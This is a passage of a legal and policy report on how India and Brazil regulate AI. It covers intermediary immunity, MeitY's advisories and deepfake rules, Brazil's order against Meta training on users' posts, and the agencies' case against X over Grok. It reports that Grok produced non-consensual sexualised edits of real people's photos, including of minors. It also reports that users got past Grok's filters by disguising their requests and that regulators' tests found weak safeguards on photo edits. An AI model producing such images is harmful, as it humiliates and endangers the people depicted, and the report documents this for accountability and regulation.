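The immunity is harder to apply to Grok's reply. The act defines an intermediary as someone who handles a record "on behalf of another person". *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, by the law firm Freshfields, uses the same phrase to describe who the rules cover. X could argue that Grok made the picture on the user's behalf, because he asked for it and chose the victim. But Grok made the picture itself, and section 79 protects only third-party information and requires a service not to select or change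 what it transmits.

The immunity therefore probably never covered those replies. India acknowledged in its AI guidelines of November 2025 that section 79 might not protect many systems that generate content. Brazilian agencies went further and treated X as a co-author of the images. No Indian court seems to have decided the question, but MeitY did not need a ruling. It treated X as an intermediary that had neglected its duties, which put at risk the immunity X certainly has for its users' posts.

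That approach works against a company that owns a social network. A developer that offers only a chatbot hosts few public posts, so it has much less immunity to lose. It might even argue that it isn't an intermediary and that the IT Rules don't bind it. It would then have no immunity from criminal law, but a prosecutor would have to show that the company, rather than its user, had committed the offence.

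### The advisory of March 2024

MeitY had already tried to control AI models more directly. On 1 March 2024 it issued an advisory telling services to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Days earlier, Google's Gemini had caused an uproar with its answer to whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Investors and startup founders protested against the advisory, and within days Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said it was meant for large platforms, not startups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label such models as possibly unreliable.

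The ministry had acknowledged that the first version of the advisory was not legally binding. The 2000 act does not let the ministry license AI models, and the ministry had no office to test them and no published standard for approving them. A company could have ignored the advisory without breaking the law, but worry about future dealings with the government can be enough to make a company comply. Google began restricting Gemini's answers about Indian elections later that month, but it may well have done so anyway, since it had announced similar limits for other countries before the advisory.

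In 2026 MeitY proposed to give its advisories legal force. A draft rule in MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), dated 30 March, would make compliance with them part of the due diligence that section 79 requires, so a service that ignored an advisory could lose its immunity. The draft also requires each advisory to name its legal basis and to be consistent with the act. The permission requirement of March 2024 would probably fail that test, since no provision of the act supports it. An advisory can only spell out duties already in the law, so MeitY would need Parliament to create this one.

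### The synthetic-media rules of February 2026

Five weeks after its letter to X, the ministry published an amendment to the IT Rules on 10 February, and the new rules took effect on 20 February. Six days later it issued a correction (MeitY, *Corrigenda*, 2026) because the English text had cited only the code of criminal procedure in places where it should also have cited the penal code.

The rules cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video created or altered by computer that looks real and shows a person or event in a way viewers would probably take for genuine. The definition excludes text. The news agency PTI's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* reported that, under the ministry's guidance, it also excludes good-faith edits that don't mislead, such as technical corrections and educational material.

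A service's duties depend on what it offers. All intermediaries must meet the removal deadlines and remind users of the rules at least every three months, according to the legal publisher SCC Online (2026). A service that lets people create synthetic media must also use technical measures to stop them from making prohibited material, including child abuse images and intimate images made without consent. It must label everything else its tool produces and, where feasible, attach a permanent digital marker. The ministry dropped an October 2025 proposal that the label cover at least 10% of an image. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer and make sure the label appears, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026).

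Labels do little for a woman whose colleague has made a nude image of her, because the image humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. The duty to prevent such images helps her more. It is close to a duty of care and would have applied to Grok in January. But the penalty is again the loss of immunity, and the rules do not provide for an inspector to test whether a company's safeguards work.

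The ministry also shortened the time that services have to respond. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, its set of answers to common questions, gives these changes:

| What starts the clock | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| An order from a court or the government | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or a morphed image | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other requests by users to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |

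Of these, the two-hour limit should help victims most. A woman who finds a sexualised deepfake of herself can complain directly to the service, without going to the police, and the image should be gone within two hours. Victims still have to find the images themselves, though. The rules also make large platforms search automatically for exact copies of material removed under an official order, but a victim's own complaint may not trigger that search.

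### Fast deadlines and over-removal

A service risks its immunity if it leaves up an unlawful post but loses very little by removing a lawful one, so with three hours to decide, it will usually remove first. Meta has reportedly connected its systems directly to Sahyog, the government portal that sends removal notices to platforms, so that no employee reviews the notices (Iyer, 2026, *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*). Police and other agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses through the portal between March and July 2026 (Sinha, 2026, *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*).

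*What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, Reuters, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the jump to its automated search for identical copies, not to the number of legal requests. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many removals were mistakes, since one order can now take down thousands of copies.

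Individual posts provide better evidence of mistakes. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party sued Meta and the government on 25 November over restricted posts that included a birthday greeting and a wedding invitation. It says the posts had only the name or photograph of the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi, in common. Meta's software may match photographs without reading captions. That could explain some of these cases, because the software would then restrict every harmless post that reused a picture from an unlawful one. Sinha reports that Instagram, which Meta owns, also restricted the cartoonist Satish Acharya's account and the legal news site LiveLaw's reels about Supreme Court hearings.

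None of these posts was a sexualised deepfake. The objection is strong against the three-hour limit and the automated search, because a police officer can order the removal of political speech and the software then applies the order to more posts. It is weaker against the two-hour limit for intimate images, because someone usually loses only a photograph if a removal is mistaken, while a late removal can do the victim much more harm. The ministry could have shortened only the deadline for intimate images.

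### X's court challenge

X was already fighting the removal system in court before the Grok affair. It argues that section 79(3)(b), under which officials send notices through Sahyog, only describes when a service loses its immunity and gives nobody the power to order a removal. X says the government would have to use section 69A for that, which allows blocking on narrower grounds and with safeguards. The Supreme Court upheld section 69A in 2015 partly because officials must give written reasons and let the people affected be heard.

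The government's lawyers replied that a Sahyog notice is not a blocking order, because a service that ignores it loses only its immunity and can still defend the post in court. That is a fair reading of the clause, but few companies would take that risk for a user's post with three hours to decide. In August 2026 the government defended the faster deadlines as a measure against deepfakes, in a statement carried by IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). It also points to safeguards in force since 15 November 2025. Only senior officials may send notices, they must give reasons, and a more senior official reviews the notices each month. Outsiders can do little to check whether the safeguards work. Surya (2026), in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover*, reported that a freedom-of-information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered.

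In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge, holding among other things that X could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech because that right belongs to citizens. A foreign company can therefore contest the ministry's powers under the statute, but must rely on Indian users to make the free-speech case. Some have done so, including the comedian Kunal Kamra in Bombay.

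X appealed, but on 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court paused its appeal, Kamra's case and two others while it considered the government's request to hear them itself, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. X was also asking the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction that it join the portal, as Live Law's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reported in August. The Delhi High Court will next hear the Congress youth wing's case on 18 January 2027. Until one of these courts intervenes, officials can keep sending notices, and X has three hours to answer each one, whether it concerns a cartoon or a deepfake.

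## Brazil: stopping Meta from training on Brazilians' posts

In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. The ANPD stepped in at an earlier stage than the governments of India, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, which acted after Grok had made its images. It relied only on the country's general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD. The order lasted two months, after which the ANPD let Meta train on adults' posts under stricter conditions.

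### The policy and the order

On 22 May 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide so that it could train generative AI on what people published on Facebook and Instagram. That included photographs, videos and captions but not private messages, according to an analysis on the legal site Migalhas. Meta told its European users by email and through the apps. Brazilians could find out only by opening Meta's privacy pages, although Facebook alone had 102 million active users in the country.

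The policy took effect on 26 June. The same day, the consumer group Idec (2024) complained to the ANPD, pointing out that Meta had notified users in Europe but not in Brazil. Idec credits its complaint for the ANPD's response, but according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, the ANPD opened the inspection on its own initiative.

On 2 July, six days after the policy took effect, the ANPD issued a preventive measure that suspended the training. BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil* reported that the order also protected people without a Meta account, who may appear in other people's photographs, and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,800) for each day of non-compliance. Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024 was more than $160 billion, or roughly $8,800 every two seconds, so the fine is unlikely to have worried the company.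 But the LGPD also lets the ANPD ban a company from processing data, which could harm Meta's subsidiary and large advertising business in Brazil.

### Why "legitimate interest" was not enough

Meta justified the training on the ground of legitimate interest, which lets a company use people's data without asking them, provided that its purpose doesn't override their rights. Miriam Wimmer, the ANPD director whose reasoning the board adopted, found strong signs that this ground did not cover the training.

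Her main objection concerned sensitive data, a category that includes religion, political opinion, health and sexual life. The LGPD allows companies to use such data only with consent or for a few listed purposes, such as fraud prevention, and legitimate interest is not one of them. Public posts contain a lot of sensitive data. A photograph taken at a church service or a Pride march can reveal a person's religion or sexuality, even if the caption mentions neither.

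The ANPD added that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest even if no sensitive data were involved, because a company must respect what people could reasonably expect when they shared their data. Brazilians had posted to keep in touch with family and friends, in many cases years before Meta announced its plans. Clear notice and an easy way to refuse might have helped Meta's case, but it had sent Brazilians no notice, and reaching the opt-out form took eight steps. In 2021 the ANPD had recommended that Meta make its privacy policy comply fully with the law.

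The LGPD requires any use of children's and teenagers' data to be in their best interest. A company can still rely on legitimate interest, but it must document how it weighed its own interest against theirs. Meta's policy did not explain how AI training would benefit children or how the company would limit the risks. Human Rights Watch had recently found photographs of Brazilian children in data used to build image generators. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024), the group's researcher Hye Jung Han said that the ANPD's order would help protect children from having pictures shared with family and friends used against them.

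Meta could answer most of these objections with an email and a shorter form. The objection about sensitive data was much harder to meet, because telling people about the training is not the same as getting their consent. Meta would have had to ask each user for permission or filter out every post that revealed something sensitive, and no filter could do that reliably. Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024) considers the July order sound under the LGPD.

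### Meta's response

Meta called the order a setback for innovation that would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians. It asked the ANPD to lift the suspension or at least give it more time to certify that it had stopped. On 10 July the ANPD refused to lift the suspension because Meta had described safeguards without giving dates or evidence that they were in place. It gave Meta five more working days for the certification.

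NDTV reported that Meta withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil in mid-July while it negotiated. The ANPD had suspended only training on personal data, so withdrawing the tools was Meta's own choice. Meta may have been cautious, since a chatbot also takes in personal data when people talk to it. The withdrawal also put pressure on the ANPD, because users who lost a feature might blame the regulator.

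On 30 August the ANPD approved Meta's compliance plan and lifted the suspension for adults' data. Meta began sending notices on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024). Under the plan, Meta had to wait at least 30 days after notifying users before starting the new processing, so training on Brazilians' posts could not resume until early October.

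### What users gained and what Meta kept

| Issue | ANPD's objection in July | Position after 30 August |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None sent to Brazilian users | Emails and app notifications at least 30 days ahead, and clearer privacy pages |
| Opting out | Eight steps to reach the form | A direct link with fewer clicks, also open to people without an account |
| Under-18s | No explanation of how training served their interests | Training on their data still banned |
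| Adults' public posts | Legitimate interest probably not a valid ground | Meta may use them unless the person objects |
| Sensitive data | Legitimate interest not available | Left to the continuing inspection |

Meta also promised to pseudonymise data before training, by replacing names and other identifiers, and to guard against attempts to identify the people the data described. It did not have to ask for consent.

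The ban on using minors' data was the most valuable gain, but it is hard to enforce. Meta can exclude accounts whose owners give an age under 18. That would miss a toddler in a parent's public photograph, whom the ban also protects. The August decision did not explain how Meta would find such pictures. Outsiders can do little to check whether Meta complies. An ANPD (2025) technical note proposed that groups such as Idec that take part in inspections should normally be allowed one submission and see only the public documents.

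The decision also did not settle what should happen to data Meta had already used. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had said in September 2023 that the company trained its AI assistant on public Facebook and Instagram posts, so some Brazilian posts may have gone into its models before the policy changed. Opting out can keep a person's later posts out of future training, but Meta cannot easily remove the influence of earlier posts from a finished model. Meta also publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, and no Brazilian order could recall those copies.

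Critics could object that the order delayed Meta AI, the company's chatbot, which reached Brazil on 9 October, about eleven weeks after Argentina, Mexico and several other Latin American countries. The delay was modest, and part of it came from Meta's decision to withdraw tools that the ANPD had not banned. A more serious objection came from Ronaldo Lemos, of the Institute of Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, who argued that Meta was punished for being open about its training and that other companies would very likely respond by disclosing less. The ANPD learned of Meta's plans from a published policy, and it would have much more trouble spotting a developer that quietly copied Brazilian posts from the web. However, Meta had been much less open with Brazilians than with Europeans.

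It is easier to argue that the final terms were too weak. Most people never change a default setting, so an opt-out probably leaves most adults' posts available for training, including those of people who never open the email. The terms also left the use of sensitive data unresolved. If Wimmer's reasoning in July was right, a clearer notice could not make the training lawful. The ANPD acknowledged in August that the legal question was still open and does not seem to have answered it since. In the meantime, Meta can use the posts, and a later ruling against it would be hard to apply to models it has already trained.

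### X and the training of Grok

In July 2024 the ANPD also began investigating how X Corp used people's posts to train Grok. In October, when X announced new terms that would let it use posts for AI training from 15 November, the ANPD said it would call in the company's representatives, Agência Brasil (2024) reported.

The ANPD had suspended Meta's training altogether, but it restricted X's only in part. On 13 December it gave X five days to stop using the data of under-18s. X also had to switch off data sharing for their accounts and say whether its privacy impact assessments applied to Brazil, according to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024). According to a summary by the consultancy Brownpipe, X also had to exclude private accounts and messages and rewrite a clause that let it use posts "for any purpose". To prove that it had stopped using minors' data,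 X could submit technical evidence or simply a declaration signed by its legal representatives.

These terms resemble Meta's final terms, and the ANPD probably started from the August settlement. In a planning document, the ANPD (2025) counted the halt in training on children's data among its results and made AI an enforcement priority for 2026 and 2027.

The inspection of X was still open in January 2026, about eighteen months after it began, according to a technical note by the ANPD (2026). The authority does not seem to have decided whether X may train Grok on adults' posts. During the inspection, X said it had safeguards against Grok repeating its training data and against people misusing Grok, and that its safety team rated the overall risks minimal. Those safeguards covered only text, and by the time ANPD officials wrote the note, Grok had flooded X with sexualised images. The officials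 concluded that X might have underestimated the risks.

### Speed and reach

The ANPD issued its order six days after Meta's policy took effect. By contrast, its sanction cases that ended in 2024 took an average of 609 days from formal charge to first decision, not counting the investigation beforehand, and it concluded none in 2025, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). The ANPD relied on borrowed staff and had no permanent employees of its own, so it could act quickly only by issuing provisional orders.

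Appeals can also weaken such orders. In November 2024, the ANPD ordered TikTok to switch off a feed that people could watch without signing up. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, appealed, and the authority put the order on hold and partly reconsidered it, according to the director Sabbat (2024) in *Voto nº 9/2024/DIR-AS/CD*. Meta's request for reconsideration did not pause the order against it, so the company remained under pressure to offer a plan.

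Stopping a company from training on Brazilians' posts does not stop its model from altering their photographs. When a user asks Grok to undress a woman in Recife, he supplies her photograph. The model can alter it even if none of her posts went into training, because it learned what bodies look like from other pictures. The ANPD's orders on training data therefore could not have prevented the images of January 2026. To address those, the agency had to argue that making a picture of an identifiable person is itself a use of her personal data.

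## Brazil: three agencies against X over Grok

In January 2026 the ANPD joined federal prosecutors and Senacon, the national consumer secretariat, in a case against X over Grok's sexualised images. The case relied on consumer, child-protection, internet and data-protection law. The agencies did not block Grok. In February they found X's changes insufficient, but by early December none seems to have fined X or sued it over the images.

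### The complaints and X Brasil's first letter

In early January, the governing Workers' Party (PT), the consumer group Idec and Érika Hilton, a congresswoman from the left-wing party PSOL, asked the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF) to investigate and suspend Grok (Dias, *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*, 2026). The MPF prosecutes federal crimes and can also sue companies on behalf of the public.

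Hilton and Idec also complained to the ANPD, which received both complaints on 14 January. Idec asked it to suspend Grok in Brazil, according to BNamericas' *Consumer Defense Institute asks ANPD to suspend Grok, X's AI, in Brazil* (2026). The children's rights group Instituto Alana and the digital policy secretariat of the president's office complained too. Hilton objected that Grok edited photographs other people had posted without checking whether they consented or how old they were. She accused X of knowing about the abuse and failing to ban users who asked for illegal images.

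X Brasil, the company's subsidiary in São Paulo, replied on 19 January in a letter to the Justice Ministry's digital rights secretariat. It marked the letter confidential, but the government later published it. X Brasil acknowledged failures in X's policies but said that its own role was limited and that the @Grok account was like "any other user account on the platform". The secretariat answered that if the policies had failed, X had launched the service with a design defect. That conclusion helps a consumer case, because Brazil's consumer code makes a supplier liable for a defective service without proof of fault. The secretariat urged other agencies to act together.

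### Why a fake picture is personal data

The ANPD's inspectors set out their reasoning in Technical Note 1/2026, signed on 20 January. The LGPD defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. The inspectors concluded that synthetic content meets this definition whenever it refers, even indirectly, to such a person. A company that generates such content is therefore processing personal data and needs a legal ground to do so.

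A fake nude that a woman's colleagues recognise as her is information about her, even if Grok generated the whole body. X could object that the image contains no information about anyone because she never posed for it, but the LGPD also covers false information and gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

The argument also counters a defence X could raise if only the original photograph counted as personal data, namely that the woman had already made it public. The LGPD lets companies reuse public data only in ways compatible with the purpose for which the person published it, and the officials found that sexualised edits fail this test. Their reasoning also protects people who have never had an X account, since any user can upload their photographs.

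The officials went further where the software uses biometric data, such as measurements of a face. They consider the resulting picture sensitive data, which the LGPD regulates more strictly. Some edited photographs may not involve biometric data, since a model can alter a picture without measuring the face to identify anyone. In *The Grok case in Brazil*, privacy lawyer Henrique Fabretti Moraes asks whether synthetic images now count as biometric data and expects the ANPD's interpretation to matter beyond Grok.

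Victims' compensation could depend on whether the images count as sensitive data. Feitoza and Lins explain in *Grok, sexualização e nudez infantil* (2026) that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice presumes harm when a company misuses sensitive data, but requires victims to prove harm when the data is ordinary. They argue that any image of a person's body is sensitive, which would make it unnecessary to decide whether the image is biometric data.

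X's other obvious objection is that the user chose the photograph and typed the request. The officials replied that the harm occurs only because the model processes the picture, and that X had deliberately built this feature into its network, so X was responsible for preventing abuse. If the ANPD could pursue only the user, the LGPD might not apply at all to someone who kept such a picture private, because it exempts individuals who use data for purely private purposes.

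Before Grok existed, X had banned non-consensual nudity in 2019 and sexual content involving minors in 2020. The 2019 ban covers images that put one person's face on another's naked body. The officials argued that people could reasonably expect X's own tool not to produce content that X prohibited, and that X had breached the good faith the LGPD requires by letting Grok produce it.

### The ANPD's own tests

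Between 9 and 16 January the inspectors tested free web versions of Grok. They used photographs of one of their own staff and no images of children. They first asked for nude images of a named person without uploading a photograph. Grok produced the images but blurred them and blocked the download. It refused requests to remove the blur and to show invented people in similar scenes.

Then they uploaded real photographs and asked Grok to alter them, and this time it replaced the person's clothes and put the person in an intimate, sexualised setting. Its safeguards were therefore weaker for edits of uploaded photographs, the kind of request that had caused the scandal.

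The test was small, and the officials did not report how many requests they made or how often Grok complied. They did not describe any attempts through the @Grok account on X, and some attempts may predate the restrictions X announced on 14 January. But they published a description of what they had tried, which none of the three Southeast Asian governments seems to have done before restoring access. The officials concluded that Grok had a structural fault in how it handled personal data. A few tests on one employee's photographs could not establish that alone, and the officials also relied on press reports and foreign investigations.

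### What the agencies demanded

On 20 January the MPF, Senacon and ANPD sent X Brasil a joint recommendation with five demands:

1. Stop Grok immediately from generating sexualised images, videos or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their permission, in every version and subscription plan.
2. Set up procedures within 30 days to find and delete such material already on X.
3. Enforce X's own rules on non-consensual nudity and child exploitation, suspend offending accounts permanently, and send monthly reports from the end of February.
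4. Give people an effective way to complain about synthetic sexual content that shows them.
5. Write a data protection impact assessment specifically for the content Grok makes from people's photographs, videos and voices.

X Brasil had until 27 January to confirm that it had met the first demand and to give a timetable for the others. A recommendation is not binding, but the agencies warned that they could go to court or impose sanctions if X ignored it. The provisions they cited included article 12 of the internet law, which allows fines of up to 10% of a group's revenue in Brazil and the suspension of its activities.

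Idec considered the recommendation far too weak without a suspension. The ANPD could have issued a binding order at once, as it had against Meta in 2024. Its inspectors had proposed in the technical note that, if joint action proved impossible, the ANPD should act alone and order X to stop Grok from making the images.

Acting jointly let the agencies apply more laws and put X on notice, so the company could not later plead ignorance. But the ANPD and Senacon took 22 days to turn the main demand into an order, and Reuters reporters were still obtaining sexualised images from Grok during that time. Idec had the stronger argument, at least on the first demand, because the ANPD had already tested Grok and found that it complied with such requests.

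### The consumer and child-protection arguments

The agencies treated X as a supplier under the consumer code because it runs a digital service as a business. The code requires suppliers to avoid risks to people's safety, inform consumers properly and prevent harm. The agencies argued that a tool for sexualising real people without their consent breaches these duties and the civil code's protection of a person's image. This is probably their strongest argument under consumer law, and even a woman who has never used X can rely on it.

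The agencies also accused X of misleading advertising. X promises in its published rules "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and immediate suspension for anyone who posts non-consensual intimate images. The agencies reasoned that if X tolerated this material, it was not delivering the service it described. This argument is weaker, because a ban on certain posts is not a promise that nobody will break it, and few people join a social network because of its rules on nudity. X is still in a worse position than a company whose moderators miss a post, because its own chatbot was producing the forbidden material.

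On harm to children, the agencies relied mainly on the Child and Adolescent Statute of 1990, which protects a child's image and psychological integrity and makes everyone responsible for preventing violations. It also sets a prison term of one to three years for altering a photograph to make a child seem to take part in a sexual scene. The agencies argued that X gave users the means to commit this crime. Prosecutors cannot charge the company itself, so the statute's civil provisions are more useful against X, including one that makes companies liable if they neglect prevention. The ANPD's inspectors also noted that app stores rated Grok as suitable for 12-year-olds. The agencies cited a newer child-protection statute with explicit design duties, but it would not take effect for several weeks.

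For adult women, they cited the penal code's offence of psychological violence, which carries a longer sentence if the offender used AI to alter the victim's image or voice. This offence, too, is easier to apply to the user than to X.

### Is X a co-author?

X's main protection was article 19 of the 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet. It shielded online services from liability for their users' posts unless they disobeyed a court order to remove them. Article 21 already made an exception for intimate images, under which a service becomes liable if it fails to remove them after a notice from the person shown.

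The agencies argued that article 19 probably did not cover Grok's pictures. They called X "a co-author of such content, and not merely its intermediary", because Grok makes the image at a user's request (English translation by Nascimento, 2026, in *Brazil recommends X block sexualized content using Grok*). Mariana Valente, a law professor at the University of St. Gallen, made the same point to Dias and added that Grok's picture is posted automatically on a network that belongs to the same group.

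India's ministry avoided this question by accusing X of neglecting its duties as an intermediary. The Brazilian position is bolder and fits the facts better, but no Brazilian court seems to have tested it on an AI system. The agencies also weakened their case by writing that X had created Grok, although xAI had created it. If a judge treated X and xAI as unrelated companies, xAI would be the co-author and X could again claim to be hosting someone else's pictures.

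### The 2025 ruling on article 19

The agencies also had a fallback if a court rejected the co-author argument. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court declared article 19 partly unconstitutional because it did not sufficiently protect important constitutional rights. The court replaced the single rule with several:

- For most unlawful posts, a service becomes liable if it fails to remove them after a complaint.
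- Victims of alleged defamation still need a court order, and article 19 also continues to protect email and private messaging.
- For paid advertisements and networks of bots, the court presumes that the service is liable.
- For especially serious material, including sexual crimes against children and crimes against women because of their sex, the service has a duty of care to prevent mass circulation, even if nobody has complained.

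A company breaches its duty of care only if there is a "systemic failure", meaning that it lacked adequate measures to prevent or remove such material. A single post that escapes its filters is not enough. Grok's images fit this standard unusually well because one feature produced millions of them. The standard is also why the agencies asked for monthly reports, in which X would have to show that it had no systemic failure.

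The court's new rules exclude strict liability, or liability without fault, but the consumer code imposes it for defective services. The co-author argument therefore affects what a victim must prove as well as whether X is immune. If a judge treats Grok's pictures as users' posts, a victim must prove that X ignored her complaint or failed systemically, but if the judge treats them as X's own product, she must prove only the defect and the harm it caused her.

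X answered that it already removed harmful content and that the agencies were anticipating the outcome of a case still subject to appeal. The pending appeal was a reasonable ground for objecting to the monthly reports, but not to most of the recommendation, because the consumer code, the LGPD and article 21 do not depend on the ruling. Yasmin Curzi, a legal researcher at the University of Virginia, told Dias that child abuse material and the use of minors' data without consent were illegal whatever happened to article 19.

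### The separate-companies defence

X Brasil added to its defence in a second letter on 27 January, saying that X Corp, the American company behind the network, and xAI, which ran the @Grok account, operated independently of X Brasil. The subsidiary said it had no "technical or legal means" to intervene in how the platform worked.

If a court accepted this, xAI would count as another user of X, and its pictures would count as third-party posts. X Brasil, the only one of the companies with an office in Brazil, would be considered to have no control over the network or the chatbot. The agencies had addressed their recommendation to X Brasil as the company in control of X, so X Brasil's lawyers could challenge it on that point.

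The claim about the @Grok account is hard to reconcile with X's own rules, which provide for immediate and permanent suspension of any account that X identifies as the original poster of non-consensual intimate media. If @Grok were an ordinary account, X should have considered suspending it within days. Instead, X restricted what it could draw. Curzi also pointed out that X promotes Grok, has built it into the network and profits from it together with xAI. According to Curzi, the two companies probably process data jointly, which would make both responsible under the LGPD.

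Brazilian law can hold X Brasil liable even if, as it says, nobody in its São Paulo office can change Grok. The internet law applies to a foreign company that serves the Brazilian public or belongs to a group with an establishment in Brazil, and X meets both conditions. The law makes a foreign company's Brazilian office jointly liable for fines under article 12. The consumer code can make other companies in a group pay if the responsible one does not.

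The Supreme Court had already disregarded the separation between Musk's companies in its 2024 dispute with X. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to block accounts linked to investigations of attacks on Brazilian democracy, including the riots of 8 January 2023. Musk refused and left X without a representative in Brazil, so on 30 August Moraes suspended X nationwide and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,900) for anyone who used a VPN to access it.

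Moraes justified freezing Starlink's bank accounts over X's fines by treating the two companies as part of one economic group. Starlink at first refused to block X for its customers until its accounts were unfrozen, but complied within days. In September the court moved about 18 million reais (roughly $3.3 million) from the two companies' accounts to the treasury. X then met the court's conditions, which included blocking user accounts, and the court lifted the ban on 8 October.

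The suspension harmed people who had done nothing wrong. In a hearing transcript published by the Senado Federal, a participant cited Senator Sergio Moro's figure of 22 million users and warned that the precedent could worry foreign investors. Starlink also had a better objection than X Brasil has now, because it had no part in X's conduct and its parent company, SpaceX, had shareholders besides Musk, whereas X publishes Grok's pictures on its own network.

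SpaceX, which owns Starlink, took over xAI in February 2026, so a judge enforcing a fine over Grok would have a stronger reason to look to Starlink's Brazilian income than Moraes had in 2024. But Moraes acted as a Supreme Court justice in a continuing inquiry, whereas the ANPD and Senacon cannot freeze another company's accounts without first persuading a court.

In August 2026 X Brasil filed a plan with the electoral court on how X and Grok would comply with election rules. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) repeats its defence that it cannot intervene in either service. But the plan also describes X Brasil as the legal and institutional go-between for X's operators and SpaceXAI, its name for Grok's developer, and lists Grok's safeguards among the measures against election risks. X Brasil can evidently obtain information and commitments from the companies it calls independent when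 Brazilian law requires them.

### X's figures and the February order

X Brasil told the authorities that X had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. It conceded that preventing new images was difficult because some users disguised their requests as harmless ones and Grok had trouble distinguishing degrees of undress. X had dealt with images of minors before images of adults.

These figures are small compared with the estimated 3 million sexualised images Grok had made. If X's total was worldwide, it had removed fewer than one post for every 500 such images. If the total covered only Brazil, the proportion could be much higher, but the agencies could not tell from a total whether X had removed most of the abusive images. The number of deleted posts also does not show whether Grok still makes new images of this kind.

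On 11 February the three agencies announced that X's measures were insufficient. X had supplied no technical documents or monitoring mechanism to show that the measures worked, and preliminary tests by the agencies' staff indicated that Grok was still generating sexualised content involving children and non-consenting adults, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2026). The MPF complained that some of X's information was generic or unrelated to that year's Grok incident.

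The ANPD and Senacon then ordered X to stop all versions of Grok from producing such content. X had five business days to document its safeguards and show that they worked. The MPF required monthly reports on how many posts X had removed and how many accounts it had suspended. Firstpost's *Brazil gives Elon Musk's X five days to fix Grok AI* (2026) reported that X risked fines and legal action if it did not comply.

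The order improved on the recommendation because X could now face a penalty for ignoring it. But the announced terms did not require Grok to pass a test, even though the agencies had twice tested it themselves. X could therefore respond with more documents about its safeguards, and the argument over whether they worked could continue.

### From March to December

By April, X had submitted largely "self-declaratory" evidence, and the ANPD expected to reach a preliminary decision by the end of June, according to *Brazil's probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June* (Figueiredo, 2026). The ANPD does not seem to have announced one by early December. In June, *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) reported on an investigation that found Grok still making and hosting pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and female politicians.

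The ANPD had many other cases. In November, *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that the authority had not concluded 78% of its sanction proceedings and still had 28 under analysis. If both figures describe the same set of cases, it had finished only about eight. Politics may also have played a part, since a confrontation with X that ended in another suspension would have been politically damaging in an election year.

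The ANPD can finish a large case, though. On 25 August the ANPD (2026) fined TikTok 153.7 million reais (roughly $28 million) for failing to protect children's data, and its owner, ByteDance, agreed to a compliance plan. Fines are capped at 50 million reais per violation, so the total implies at least four violations. The case probably grew out of a dispute in which the ANPD ordered TikTok to switch off a feed in November 2024, 21 months earlier. Because the cap also depends on a company's Brazilian revenue, a fine for X would probably be smaller unless the ANPD counted the revenue of Musk's other companies.

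The agencies also turned to other services. In August the Justice Ministry asked for 80 sites that offered nudification tools to be blocked (Jornal de Brasília, *Ministério pede bloqueio de 80 sites que têm ferramentas de IA*, 2026). By late November the ministry, the ANPD and the Federal Police were checking platforms' safeguards against AI-made images of child sexual abuse (Jornal de Brasília, *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil*, 2026). The ANPD has also planned monitoring under two platform decrees issued in May (ANPD, 2026).

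None of this compensates the women whose pictures Grok altered. One of them told the news site g1 in January that she felt dirty after Grok altered a photo to show her in a bikini. She can sue, but many victims never learn that the images exist. Feitoza and Lins therefore favour a collective action, which the MPF could bring for everyone affected if it can establish that people in Brazil produced the images. A judge could award damages to the victims as a group or to society as a whole. The MPF has had X's letters, the ANPD's tests and its own finding of insufficient safeguards since February, but it does not seem to have filed such a suit.

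## Brazil: a child-protection statute and two platform decrees

When three Brazilian agencies asked X in January 2026 to stop Grok from undressing people in images, no Brazilian rule expressly barred an AI service from making such images. One has been in force since 20 July, although the country's AI bill is still in the Chamber of Deputies. The ban is an article in one of two platform decrees that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed in May. The ANPD enforces both decrees, along with a child-protection statute that took effect in March. Only a few articles in the decrees are about AI. Most of the new rules cover online services in general, and many of them apply to chatbots.

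### The digital child statute

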